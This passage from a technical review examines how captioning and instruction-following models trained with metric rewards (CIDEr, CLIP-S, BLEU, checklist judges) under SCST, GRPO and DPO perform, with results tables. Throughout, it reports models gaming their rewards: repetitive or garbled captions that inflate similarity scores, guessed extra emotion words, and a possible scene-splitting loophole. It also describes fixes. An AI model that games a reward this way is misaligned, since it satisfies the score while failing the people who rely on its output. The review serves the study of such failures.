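The second version lowered CIDEr from 127.7 to 103.1, which would normally count as a failure, but people noticed no loss in quality in a small sample of 50 images. Five workers per image compared its captions with the original model's. They rated the new captions more specific, at 3.34 against a fixed 3.00 for the original, and about the same in correctness (4.45 against 4.42) and fluency (4.84 against 4.83).

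### One sentence for a whole test set

In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) tested an extreme case of generic wording, in which every test item gets the same caption. For each dataset, they chose the training caption that scored the highest BLEU when used this way. Each table cell gives that caption's score, followed by the score of a strong captioning system. VATEX contains video clips with ten English captions each, and Flickr30k contains photographs.

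| Dataset | Sentence | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | A pizza is sitting on top of a table | 9.1 / 34.4 | 10.5 / 26.5 | 7 / 106 |
| Flickr30k | A man in a blue shirt standing in front of a building | 12.2 / 27.1 | 11.6 / 21.7 | 7 / 58 |
| MSVD | A man is playing | 30.6 / 47.9 | 23.4 / 35.0 | 15 / 78 |
| VATEX | A man is working out in front of a group of people | 14.0 / 39.1 | 13.6 / 25.8 | 5 / 73 |

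On MSVD, a four-word caption that does not depend on the video gets almost two thirds of the strong system's BLEU-4 score. Its METEOR score is within a point of the 24.3 that a 2015 captioning system achieved. MSVD has up to 41 references per clip, so a short, common phrase is likely to match one of them.

The trick works far less well on CIDEr-D, where it gets 7% to 19% of the strong system's score. The search maximized BLEU, so another sentence might do better on CIDEr-D, but the rarity weights would limit the score of any sentence built from common phrases. This fits the earlier argument that the weights penalize a caption that suits every image in the dataset, but do not reward a detail that most people leave out when describing a particular image.

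A second experiment shows that a model loses little CIDEr-D by never learning rare words. Caglayan and colleagues took one human caption per COCO image, scored it against the other four, and then replaced all words that occur fewer than 30 times in the training captions with a meaningless token. This affected 1.44% of the words and lowered CIDEr-D from 89.6 to 88.2. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowered the score by 0.7 points. Replacing every "a" lowered it by 40.6, because "a" is part of many longer sequences.

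### Similarity between image and caption as the reward

One response to generic wording was to change the training captions. *One Reference or Many?* (2026) cites the example of CapsFusion, which uses a language model to merge a web caption and a synthetic one into a single richer target. Another response was to change how a trained model chooses words. In *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023), guiding the model more strongly towards the image made it easier to find the right picture from the caption, but lowered CIDEr.

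Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, replaced the reward itself. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on image-text pairs from the web. Each turns its input into a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Cho and colleagues used the cosine between the two vectors as the reward for an image $I$ and a caption $c$:

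$$\text{CLIP-S}(I,c) = 2.5\,\max\big(\cos(f_{\text{image}}(I),\,f_{\text{text}}(c)),\,0\big).$$

The image-text similarity formula doesn't use reference captions. A phrase that fits thousands of images does little to distinguish the right image from the wrong ones, so CLIP's training should favour details.

Using CLIP's image-text similarity as the reward made captions more specific but also ungrammatical. For a view of aircraft through an airport window, one caption mentioned the fog but ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP was trained to match images with texts, not to assess grammar, so a string of relevant words can score very well.

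To fix this, Cho and colleagues damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They added a small network to CLIP's text encoder and trained both to distinguish intact captions from damaged ones while continuing CLIP's usual image-text matching task. The network outputs a probability $g(c)$ that a caption is grammatical, and the new reward is $\text{CLIP-S}(I,c) + 2g(c)$. With this reward, the model captioned the airport image "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". Only one of the five reference captions mentions the wet ground, and the CIDEr-trained model's caption left it out.

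The table's last two columns give the share of COCO images that a search model ranked first when given their captions, and the share of annotators' background phrases that the captions covered. The background column comes from a new set of 1,000 images, for which five annotators each described the background, objects and relations separately.

| Reward | CIDEr | Right image first | Background covered |
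|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 110.3 | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 42.5% | 20.8% |
| CIDEr and CLIP-S | 124.6 | 24.4% | 13.0% |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8% | 21.8% |

With human reference captions, the search model found the right image only 29.5% of the time, less often than with captions from either version without CIDEr. But the search model was itself a version of CLIP, so this test is too similar to the reward to prove much, and the garbled captions did best on it. The background figures are better evidence because they compare the captions with words that people chose. Adding CLIP-S to CIDEr, much as SPIDEr adds SPICE, changed little, probably because CIDEr varies far more between captions and so dominates the sum.

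Cho and colleagues also showed people pairs of captions for 50 images, with ten judgments per pair. Captions from the model trained with the grammar term in its reward won 51.0% of the overall comparisons with the CIDEr-trained model, lost 30.8% and tied in the rest. Their lead was widest on background, at 53.9% to 25.4%. Their lead over the cross-entropy model was much smaller, at 49.0% to 41.8% overall and 44.6% to 44.2% on relations between objects. Part of the win over CIDEr may therefore be because the CIDEr-trained model captioned these images poorly, as they came from a different dataset than the training images.

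### Five more scores, and the captions they produced

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, used reinforcement learning to look for faults in five scores that compare a caption directly with the image. All five had agreed well with human ratings. The title refers to an anecdote about colonial Delhi, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Ma and colleagues trained a captioning model with cross-entropy, then continued with SCST, using each score as the reward. Before SCST, the model scored 110.5 on CIDEr and 27.4 on METEOR.

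| Reward | Rewarded score, before → after | CIDEr after | METEOR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMIC | 66.5 → 74.0 | 35.0 | 24.8 |
| CLIPScore | 73.5 → 77.2 | 52.6 | 27.3 |
| BLIPScore | 45.1 → 47.0 | 68.4 | 26.9 |
| InfoMetIC | 40.3 → 46.3 | 47.5 | 26.9 |
| InfoMetIC-plus | 10.9 → 15.2 | 38.2 | 26.9 |

Cho and colleagues used CLIPScore, and BLIPScore is the same calculation with a different network. Every rewarded score rose, but nearly all the captions became repetitive or incoherent. The caption for a dog on a rug added "a white ball with a white ball with a white", and the caption for a green bus placed it near "some trees and some trees and some green trees and some". METEOR puts little weight on extra words, so it hardly changed, except with UMIC.

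UMIC had already been trained to reject artificially damaged captions, but a captioning model could still learn to exploit its flaws. Ma and colleagues therefore used captions from a model trained to maximize CLIP's similarity score as negative examples. They paired one with a human caption for each of 113,287 training images and retrained CLIP to match the image with the human caption and not the model's. They then trained a new captioning model on the retrained CLIP's score. As a control, they retrained another copy of CLIP on the human captions only.

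The control still produced repetitive captions, at one point writing "wooden" dozens of times in a row for a cutting board. The model trained on the repaired score wrote "a wooden cutting board with some wooden utensils". Ma and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rate captions for 5,000 images, telling it to consider accuracy, coherence and repetition. On a 100-point scale, it rated captions from the model trained on the repaired score 5.7 points higher than the cross-entropy model's, 8.9 higher than the control's, and 19 to 29 higher than those from models trained on the unrepaired scores. By these ratings, training on an unrepaired score made captions 14 to 23 points worse than using no reinforcement learning.

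Agreement with human ratings would not have revealed the difference, since on a standard set of rated captions the control had a correlation of 57.4 and the repaired score 56.3. That set contains none of the faults that training produces. Ma and colleagues built a test that includes them. It checks whether a score ranks a human caption first among five human and five flawed ones, so random choice would succeed half the time. The five original scores succeeded between 31.3% and 58.4% of the time, and three of them ranked a flawed caption first more often than a human one. The repaired score reached 96.6%, but it had been trained to reject the kind of flaws used in the test.

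Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, proposed nearly the same fix, called Self-Cap. Their bad examples came from two models that gamed their rewards, one trained on CLIP-S and the other on PAC-S, a version of CLIP-S retrained on cleaner captions. The table shows results on COCO with one of their three image encoders.

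| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 112.4 | 1.5 | 24.8% |
| CIDEr | 129.0 | 1.4 | 25.7% |
| CLIP-S | 1.1 | 11.2 | not reported |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.1 | not reported |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 2.6 | 47.1% |

Moratelli and colleagues also tried hand-made bad examples, cutting captions short or repeating, swapping or replacing words. With these alone, CIDEr reached only 41.2, about the same as with unrepaired PAC-S. Adding them to the models' own bad captions lowered CIDEr from 81.4 to 60.4. Hand-made errors cover only the faults a researcher thinks of, whereas training on the score produces whichever faults raise it. Cho and colleagues' method, with its separate grammar term, did produce slightly fewer repetitions than Self-Cap when both used the same image encoder.

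With this encoder, CIDEr training did not make captions less distinctive than cross-entropy training did. With the other two encoders, it lowered the share of images found first from 21.2% to 19.8% and from 27.7% to 23.9%. Counting the models of Honda and colleagues and of Cho and colleagues, distinctiveness fell in five of seven comparisons, never by more than four percentage points. CIDEr training therefore reduces distinctiveness only slightly compared with cross-entropy, and both produce much less distinctive captions than the image-based rewards do.

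Neither 2024 paper reports human ratings of captions from its trained models, and both groups stopped after one round of repair. AREL, the adversarial method for photo stories, keeps updating its reward as the writing model changes, but the repaired CLIP does not change once training starts. A model that trains on it for longer could therefore produce captions with faults that were absent from the first round of bad captions.

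## N-gram rewards in large vision-language models (2025–2026)

The models in the earlier studies learned most of their English from caption datasets. By 2025, many researchers were instead starting from vision-language models, which are large language models that also take in images or video and can write fluent paragraphs before any caption training. The usual training algorithm also changed, from SCST to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed for language models.

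### GRPO beside SCST

Like SCST, GRPO scores sampled captions and subtracts a baseline that comes from the model itself. Instead of the greedy caption's score, it uses the average score of a group of $G$ captions sampled for the same input. It then divides by the standard deviation of the scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage of caption $i$, which sets how strongly training encourages or suppresses it.

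Suppose a model samples four captions for a clip, with CIDEr-D scores of 1.20, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and its greedy caption scores 0.95. The four sampled scores have an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.229.

| Score of the sampled caption | Weight in SCST | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | +0.25 | +1.53 |
| 0.90 | −0.05 | +0.22 |
| 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.65 |
| 0.60 | −0.35 | −1.09 |

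SCST suppresses the caption that scored 0.90, because the greedy caption did better. GRPO encourages it, because it beat the average sample.

*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* already used such an average but left out the score of the caption being evaluated. Including that score, as GRPO does, only multiplies each caption's difference from the average by the same factor, which is three quarters for a group of four.

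Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. If the four scores were 0.885, 0.855, 0.835 and 0.825, the differences would be a tenth as large, but the GRPO advantages would be exactly the same. This helps the model learn from inputs whose captions all score similarly, but it also gives trivial differences full weight. If one of four nearly identical captions scores highest because a stray "with a" matches a reference, GRPO pushes the model towards it as strongly as it would towards the only caption that named the right event.

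GRPO also limits how far the model can move. With $p_\theta$ for a caption's current probability, $p_{\text{old}}$ for its probability when the model sampled it, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for its probability under the starting model, training maximizes the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}, \qquad D_i = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta} - 1.$$

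The clipping acts within one batch of samples. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a good caption once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a bad one once it has fallen by 20%. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so clipping does not limit the total change over a long run.

The drift penalty $D_i$ compares the current model with the starting model. It is zero when both give the caption the same probability and grows as the two probabilities diverge. When a caption has become more probable, the penalty pushes its probability back down with a strength of $\beta(1 - p_{\text{ref}}/p_\theta)$, which never exceeds $\beta$. The video captioner in *RefCaptioner* (2026) samples six captions per prompt and uses a $\beta$ of 0.005, so an advantage of 1.53 is about 300 times as large as $\beta$.

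But advantages partly cancel over many samples, while the drift penalty always pulls the model back toward its starting point. Averaged over captions from the current model, the penalty's gradient equals that of cross-entropy training on the starting model's own captions, with weight $\beta$. The penalty therefore works much like Pasunuru and Bansal's mixed loss, which kept a small amount of cross-entropy training on human captions. *VCap* (2026) uses both clipping and a drift penalty, while *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), which trains on detailed image captions, uses clipping alone.

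If CIDEr-D gives a fragment a higher score than a complete caption, GRPO still encourages the fragment, as SCST does.

### CIDEr as a GRPO reward

*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (Liang, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between SCST and GRPO, using the CIDEr reward for both. The model is small by current standards, with a ResNet50 image encoder and a one-layer Transformer that writes the caption. Liang trained it on COCO with cross-entropy for 20 epochs, then continued with either 20 epochs of SCST or five epochs of GRPO with five samples per image.

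| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.3 | 26.8 | 23.7 | 50.5 | 16.4 |
| SCST | 97.6 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 52.5 | 16.4 |
| GRPO | 100.0 | 31.4 | 24.4 | 53.2 | 17.1 |

GRPO outperformed SCST on every metric, and did so again on the much smaller Flickr8k dataset, where SCST raised CIDEr from 34.2 to 36.6 and GRPO raised it to 38.3. On Flickr8k, SCST slightly lowered METEOR and SPICE, while GRPO raised both. Liang also reports that validation scores sometimes collapsed suddenly during SCST runs, while GRPO runs stayed stable.

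GRPO and SCST sampled similar numbers of captions per image (25 and 20), and SCST also generated 20 greedy captions. Liang did not test the parts of GRPO separately, so the averaged baseline alone may account for much of the 2.4-point gain on COCO.

The paper gives no human ratings, sample captions or count of broken endings, so it does not show whether the captions themselves improved. It also does not mention the end-of-sentence token. Liang says that GRPO makes captions more diverse but does not measure diversity. The rise in all five metrics is weak evidence of better captions, because Guo and colleagues' results showed that several metrics can rise together while captions break off.

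### A CIDEr reward for a language model

Chiwara and Guven (2026), in *A Semantics-First Approach to Multimodal Video Captioning with Frozen Encoders*, applied a CIDEr reward to a captioner built on Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. The captioner receives 16 frames per clip and, in one version, a single vector that represents the soundtrack. They trained it on MSR-VTT, first with cross-entropy and then with a modified form of SCST.

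Two changes are meant to keep training stable. The first scales the greedy baseline by 0.9 and by the ratio of recent sampled scores to recent greedy scores. The second adds a small bonus for spread-out word probabilities. These are the results on the validation clips.

| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with sound | 0.79 | 16.9 | 26.3 |
| SCST without the two changes | 0.11 | 7.5 | 21.2 |
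| Modified SCST, with sound | 62.0 | 46.9 | 31.1 |
| Modified SCST, video only | 64.0 | 46.5 | 31.1 |

A language model's fluency therefore did not protect it from collapse.

The rise in CIDEr from 0.79 to 62.0 greatly overstates how much the model's understanding of the videos improved. METEOR, which penalizes extra words less, rose only from 26.3 to 31.1. Chiwara and Guven attribute the low starting CIDEr score to Phi-2's wordy, conversational style. Even when they told the model to be concise, it wrote 1.69 times as many words as the references and scored about 0.85. But length cannot fully explain the low score. MSR-VTT captions average 9.3 words, so the model's captions would be about six words too long. CIDEr-D's length penalty would lower their score by roughly 40%, but 0.85 is about 99% below 62.0.

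The version without sound scored slightly higher, by 2.0 points on the validation clips and 0.6 on the test clips. Chiwara and Guven suggest that CIDEr penalizes correct details about sound because the annotators mainly described what they saw. For a dance video, the version with sound generated a caption saying that a couple were dancing "while a man narrates what they are doing", but the references they print do not mention a narrator. CIDEr's formula supports this explanation, since any n-gram absent from the references lowers the cosine. The examples are weaker evidence because Chiwara and Guven chose them to illustrate the point, and two of the three captions end in almost the same words about a man narrating, which could be a habit of the model.

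### VidChain: preferences from a dense captioning score

A metric can also guide training without scoring new samples as the model changes. *VidChain* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this for dense video captioning with two 7-billion-parameter video-language models, VTimeLLM and VideoLLaMA2.

Lee and colleagues first split the task into steps. The model states how many events the video contains, then describes the events and gives their times, in either order. They converted the existing datasets into conversations of this kind and fine-tuned the models on them with cross-entropy.

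They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers to the same question. For each step after the event count, the fine-tuned model wrote three answers. A metric scored them, and in each pair the higher-scoring answer became the preferred one. With $y^w$ for the preferred answer, $y^l$ for the other, and $\sigma$ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

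$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^w)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^l)}\right).$$

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so the loss falls to 0.41 if the probability of the preferred answer doubles and that of the other halves.

Ordinary DPO doesn't account for how much better the preferred answer is. Lee and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than a threshold, which was 10 points for VideoLLaMA2 on ActivityNet Captions. That left about 20,000 pairs, and they trained the model on these once.

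They describe METEOR, IoU and SODA as the ranking metrics but used only SODA at every step, arguing that it covers the other two. They used CIDEr only for evaluation. The table gives the results for VideoLLaMA2 when it describes the events before timing them. YouCook2 is a set of cooking videos with about eight events each.

| Training | ActivityNet: SODA | METEOR | CIDEr | YouCook2: SODA | METEOR | CIDEr |
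|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.2 | 7.7 | 32.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| Step by step | 7.7 | 8.5 | not reported | 4.5 | 5.5 | not reported |
| Step by step, then preferences | 8.8 | 8.8 | 43.9 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 23.8 |

On ActivityNet, preference training produced 1.1 of the 1.6 points gained on SODA but only 0.3 of the 1.1 gained on METEOR. On YouCook2, the step-by-step format accounted for most of the gain on both metrics. VTimeLLM's best SODA score on ActivityNet also rose, from 5.8 to 7.2.

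Lee and colleagues measured how each part of the preference training affected SODA on ActivityNet. Using pairs only for the final step raised SODA from 7.7 to 8.3, adding pairs for the intermediate step raised it to 8.6, and applying the threshold raised it to 8.8. SODA varied little with the threshold, staying between 8.8 and 9.0 for values from 5 to 15. Cross-entropy training on the preferred answers alone left SODA at 7.7, so the gain depended on the contrast with worse answers.

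Preference training also raised the average IoU from 41.9 to 44.1 in a separate test, where the model had to find the time span that matches a given description. This part of the improvement cannot come from wording tricks.

The evidence on caption quality is less clear. CIDEr on detected events fell by 36% in Song and colleagues' METEOR-trained systems. VidChain's CIDEr rose by a third, which is encouraging because CIDEr did not influence the ranking. But Lee and colleagues give no CIDEr score for the step-by-step model before preference training, so that training could have raised or lowered the score. They also report no human ratings.

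DPO leaves less room for gaming than SCST or GRPO because its preference pairs are fixed before training. The scorer is not applied to outputs generated during training, so it cannot reward exploits that first appear then. It can still reward a flaw already present in the starting model's answers if answers with that flaw score higher.

### N-gram metrics on long captions

The captions in these experiments are mostly single sentences, while current models can write whole paragraphs. *RefCaptioner*, for example, allows up to 512 tokens per caption. CIDEr-D's length penalty depends on the difference in words, whatever the length of the reference, and a difference of 30 words multiplies the score by about 0.000004. The relaxed version in CIDEr-R, by Oliveira dos Santos, divides the difference by the length of the reference:

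$$\text{Pen}_L = e^{-\left(\frac{l(c)-l(s)}{l(s)}\right)^2}.$$

The table shows how each penalty treats a caption that is 30% too long.

| Reference | Caption | CIDEr-D multiplies by | $\text{Pen}_L$ in CIDEr-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 13 words | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 40 words | 52 words | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| 100 words | 130 words | 0.000004 | 0.91 |

If references were 100 words long, a CIDEr-D reward would mostly teach a model to match their word count. Oliveira dos Santos saw this with Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram, which average 38 words, with one reference per image. A model trained on CIDEr-D described an aerial photograph with "aérea aérea aérea" and then repeated "casas" (houses) six times.

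CIDEr-R therefore adds a penalty for repetition. It compares how often each word in the caption appears there and in the reference. "A man a man a man", scored against "a man rides a horse", has one extra "a" and two extra copies of "man". These contribute factors of 1/2 and 1/3, and the sixth root of their product (the caption has six words) is 0.74. CIDEr-R raises the repetition penalty to the power 0.8 and the length penalty to the power 0.2, then multiplies the cosine by both.

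A power of 0.2 makes the length penalty very weak. Even a one-word caption keeps more than 80% of its score after the penalty, so only the cosine discourages captions that are far too short. Models trained on CIDEr-R wrote shorter captions with much less repetition, but the captions were not always accurate. For a photograph of three named women in a bookshop, the CIDEr-R model wrote that "Bárbara" was sitting in a library, a name that does not appear in the reference. On the full range of Portuguese descriptions, METEOR was 5.0 with CIDEr-R training and 7.1 with CIDEr-D training, although shorter captions would lower METEOR in any case. Oliveira dos Santos reports no human ratings of the trained models' captions.

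METEOR has no such steep length penalty, but its scores fall in a narrow range when captions are long. Miranda Paredes, Saavedra and Pizarro (2026), in *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models*, compared eight models on clips from Chilean television news and the BBC. The references are short editorial descriptions, mostly under 50 words, while the models write detailed accounts of what is on screen. METEOR ranged from 0.091 to 0.128 on the Chilean clips and from 0.119 to 0.202 on the BBC clips. The researchers consider this spread too small to tell the models apart.

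METEOR could still work as a reward despite a small spread in its scores, because GRPO divides by the spread. The small spread is a problem if the ranking is unreliable. Two n-gram metrics disagreed badly on the Chilean clips, where LLaVA-OneVision had the lowest METEOR of the eight models but the highest ROUGE-L.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen models to write long image descriptions, using ROUGE-L as the reward. GPT-4.1 then compared descriptions from each trained model with descriptions from the same model before training, and chose the better one in each pair. The ROUGE-L-trained models won fewer of these comparisons than models trained on the group's own reward, which uses a judge model to check specific requirements. With that reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate was 14.4 to 20.8 percentage points above 50%, the rate that would mean no improvement.

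### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

The best results for an n-gram reward come from outside captioning. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train language models to follow written instructions, with BLEU as the only reward. The reward for this task usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human choices between answers.

They first checked how often BLEU agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. With five reference answers from other language models, it agreed 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model of 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72%, but one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than always choosing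 the longer answer. Very long references also lowered agreement. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were 4.5 times as long as the answers, gave only 69.5%.

Chang and colleagues trained the model on the 5,000 prompts, from a pool of 50,000, on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and went through the set once. The table gives the average score on four instruction-following tests in which GPT-4.1 mini judges the answers.

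| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Cross-entropy on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

For the larger Qwen model, using BLEU as the reward gained 10.3 points, compared with 11.6 for the reward model. The random reward shows that GRPO alone would not have produced this gain. For Llama, BLEU slightly beat the reward model, but plain cross-entropy training beat both.

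Two people then compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which reward had produced which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Both raters were co-authors, though they had not helped set up the test. The BLEU-trained model also had a higher automatic fact-checking score on two of three question sets.

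The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27.1% (7B) and 51.6% (3B) of their answers with "Certainly!", which appears in under 1% of the references and so adds almost nothing to the BLEU reward. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from Qwen's earlier training. The models trained with the reward model similarly tended to start with "Sure!". The researchers removed such openings before the human comparison, so the ratings do not reflect them.

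These results contrast sharply with those of Pasunuru and Bansal, whose raters found video captions worse after BLEU training than before it. One of several possible explanations is that a fluent starting model mostly samples sensible answers, so there is seldom nonsense for BLEU to reward. Llama needed cross-entropy training on the 50,000 prompts before Chang and colleagues could use it, and Phi-2's collapse shows that fluency alone is not enough.

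Good references probably also help. A long answer from a careful writer contains facts, figures and formatting that a good answer should share, and these are harder to fake than a common phrase like "a man is". Chang and colleagues found that BLEU worked poorly for mathematics, where correct answers can look very different.

Training was also short. The model wrote 40,000 answers, while Liang's SCST run on COCO sampled more than two million captions. A longer run gives a model more chances to find and repeat whatever raises the score without improving the text. Chang and colleagues list training time among the factors they did not fully explore.

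A drift penalty should add some protection, because nonsense is very improbable under a fluent starting model. But there is little evidence that the penalty is important. The GRPO loss in *RubiCap* has no drift penalty, and the models Huang and colleagues trained with it still improved, though they used their own reward, which does not count n-grams.

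## Rewards that let a language model judge the match (2025–2026)

An n-gram reward gives a caption little credit for stating the right fact in different words. For the clip of a monkey pulling a dog's tail, "a monkey pulls a woman" scored far higher on CIDEr-D than the correct "a monkey tugs the tail of a dog". Several rewards introduced in 2025 and 2026 for video-language models compare claims instead. A language model splits the reference into short claims, such as "there is a monkey", "there is a dog" and "the monkey pulls the dog's tail". A judge model then checks which of them the new caption covers. The correct paraphrase covers all three, while the caption about a woman covers only the first.

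Stray endings such as "with a" don't increase such a reward because they contain no statement. But the reward depends on how accurate the judge is and on which statements the formula counts.

### TimeChat-Captioner

*TimeChat-Captioner* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a form of dense video captioning with very long descriptions. The model divides a video into successive scenes and describes each under six headings: events, background, camera, editing, dialogue and sound. The paper's test set, OmniDCBench, has 1,122 videos, with human-written descriptions averaging 995 words per video.

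The checklist score for a scene is the share of the reference's facts that the model's description covers:

$$\text{CheckList}(\hat c, c) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\text{Judge}(\hat c, e).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the model's description, $c$ is the reference and $E$ is the list of facts in the reference. Judge is 1 if Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash finds the fact in the description, and 0 otherwise. A description that covers 12 of 30 facts scores 0.4.

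A second metric, SodaM, combines these scores over a whole video. It matches scenes in time order by dynamic programming and computes an F-measure, as SODA does. It chooses the matches by IoU alone, unlike SODA's recommended version, so the judge needs to score only the matched pairs.

SodaM also merges scenes. Suppose a reference scene lasts 15 seconds and contains ten facts, and the model splits it into three five-second scenes that each cover three different facts. One-to-one matching would count only one of the three scenes, with an IoU of 0.33 and a checklist score of 0.3. SodaM joins their descriptions and time spans, which raises the IoU to 1 and the checklist score to 0.9.

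Yao and colleagues added merging because models tend to split videos more finely than people do. Scenes from Qwen3-Omni average 4.2 seconds, compared with 14.2 seconds in the references. Merging raised Qwen3-Omni's score from 5.6 to 14.3 and the weaker Qwen2.5-Omni's from 4.4 to 4.6. The wider gap fits the preference of human judges, who chose Qwen3-Omni in 75% of comparisons. Judging by the published percentages, there were only about twelve comparisons, of which Qwen3-Omni won nine, lost two and tied one.

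The full reward for GRPO has four parts:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{time}} + R_{\text{SodaM}}.$$

The format reward is 1 if a program can read the output as a list of timed scenes, and 0 otherwise. The length reward discourages overlong output. The timestamp reward averages the F-measure for matching scenes at IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

Yao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni with cross-entropy on 40,000 videos that Gemini-2.5-Pro had captioned, then with GRPO on 2,000 videos. The Daily-Omni column in the table gives the share of questions about a video that Gemini-2.5-Pro answered correctly from the trained model's caption alone.

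| Training | OmniDCBench (SodaM) | Daily-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.6 | 13.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 32.6 | 50.7 |
| Cross-entropy, then GRPO without the SodaM reward | 32.5 | 50.4 |
| Cross-entropy, then GRPO with the SodaM reward | 35.0 | 52.8 |

### How strong the evidence for the gain is

Training rewarded the same score that rose from 32.5 to 35.0, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the captions improved. Yao and colleagues also rescored the models with three other judges (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude-3.5-Haiku), and the GRPO model beat the cross-entropy model by 2.9, 4.1 and 4.3 points. The gain therefore does not depend on a single judge. However, all the judges applied the same formula, so any loophole in it would affect all their scores.

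The published scores are also inconsistent. Between cross-entropy training and GRPO, the score for each of the six headings rose by at least 3.5 points, but the overall score rose by only 2.4. If the overall score were an average of the six with fixed weights, it would have risen by at least 3.5 points too.

The Daily-Omni gain of 2.4 points is better evidence, because training did not reward answers to those questions. But this test also favours coverage, since a false statement lowers the score only if a question touches on it. Although timing had its own reward, the timing F-measure fell from 62.4 to 61.2 and the average IoU from 70.8 to 69.6.

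N-gram metrics measure the quality of captions this long poorly. Three experts made 129 blind comparisons between captions from five systems. Excluding ties, SodaM with the Gemini judge agreed with the experts' choice in 77.9% of cases, compared with 60.7% for SODA, 55.7% for METEOR and 47.5% for CIDEr.

As in the original test of CIDEr, though, most of the systems (four of the five) had not been trained on the score being tested. SodaM scores ranged from 4.6 to 35.0, so many pairs were easy to rank. About 13 comparisons were between the GRPO model and its cross-entropy version, but Yao and colleagues don't report a separate result for them. The study therefore supports SodaM more as a measure of existing captions than as a training reward.

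### What a coverage score leaves unpenalized

The checklist score counts only the facts a description covers. A description that covers 12 of 30 facts scores 0.4, and adding ten false statements doesn't change that unless one of them leads the judge to withdraw credit for a fact. Only the length reward discourages guessing, because a guess with any chance of matching a fact raises the expected checklist score, whereas under SPICE a guess needed roughly a 10% chance of matching to be worthwhile.

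*AffectGPT-R1* (2025) reports this behaviour in a related task, where a model names the emotions in a video and is rewarded for matching reference labels. Synonyms did not lower the score, and each extra word was another chance of a match, so the model learned to write long answers full of emotion words. One of the remedies divides the reward by one plus the number of surplus labels, so an answer with three surplus labels gets a quarter of the reward.

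Merging creates another possible loophole, because a model could cut a video into dozens of tiny scenes without lowering its caption score. Yao and colleagues address this in an appendix, arguing that tiny scenes would ruin the timing scores, which they describe there as one-to-one matches, and that SodaM agreed with human judges even with merging turned on.

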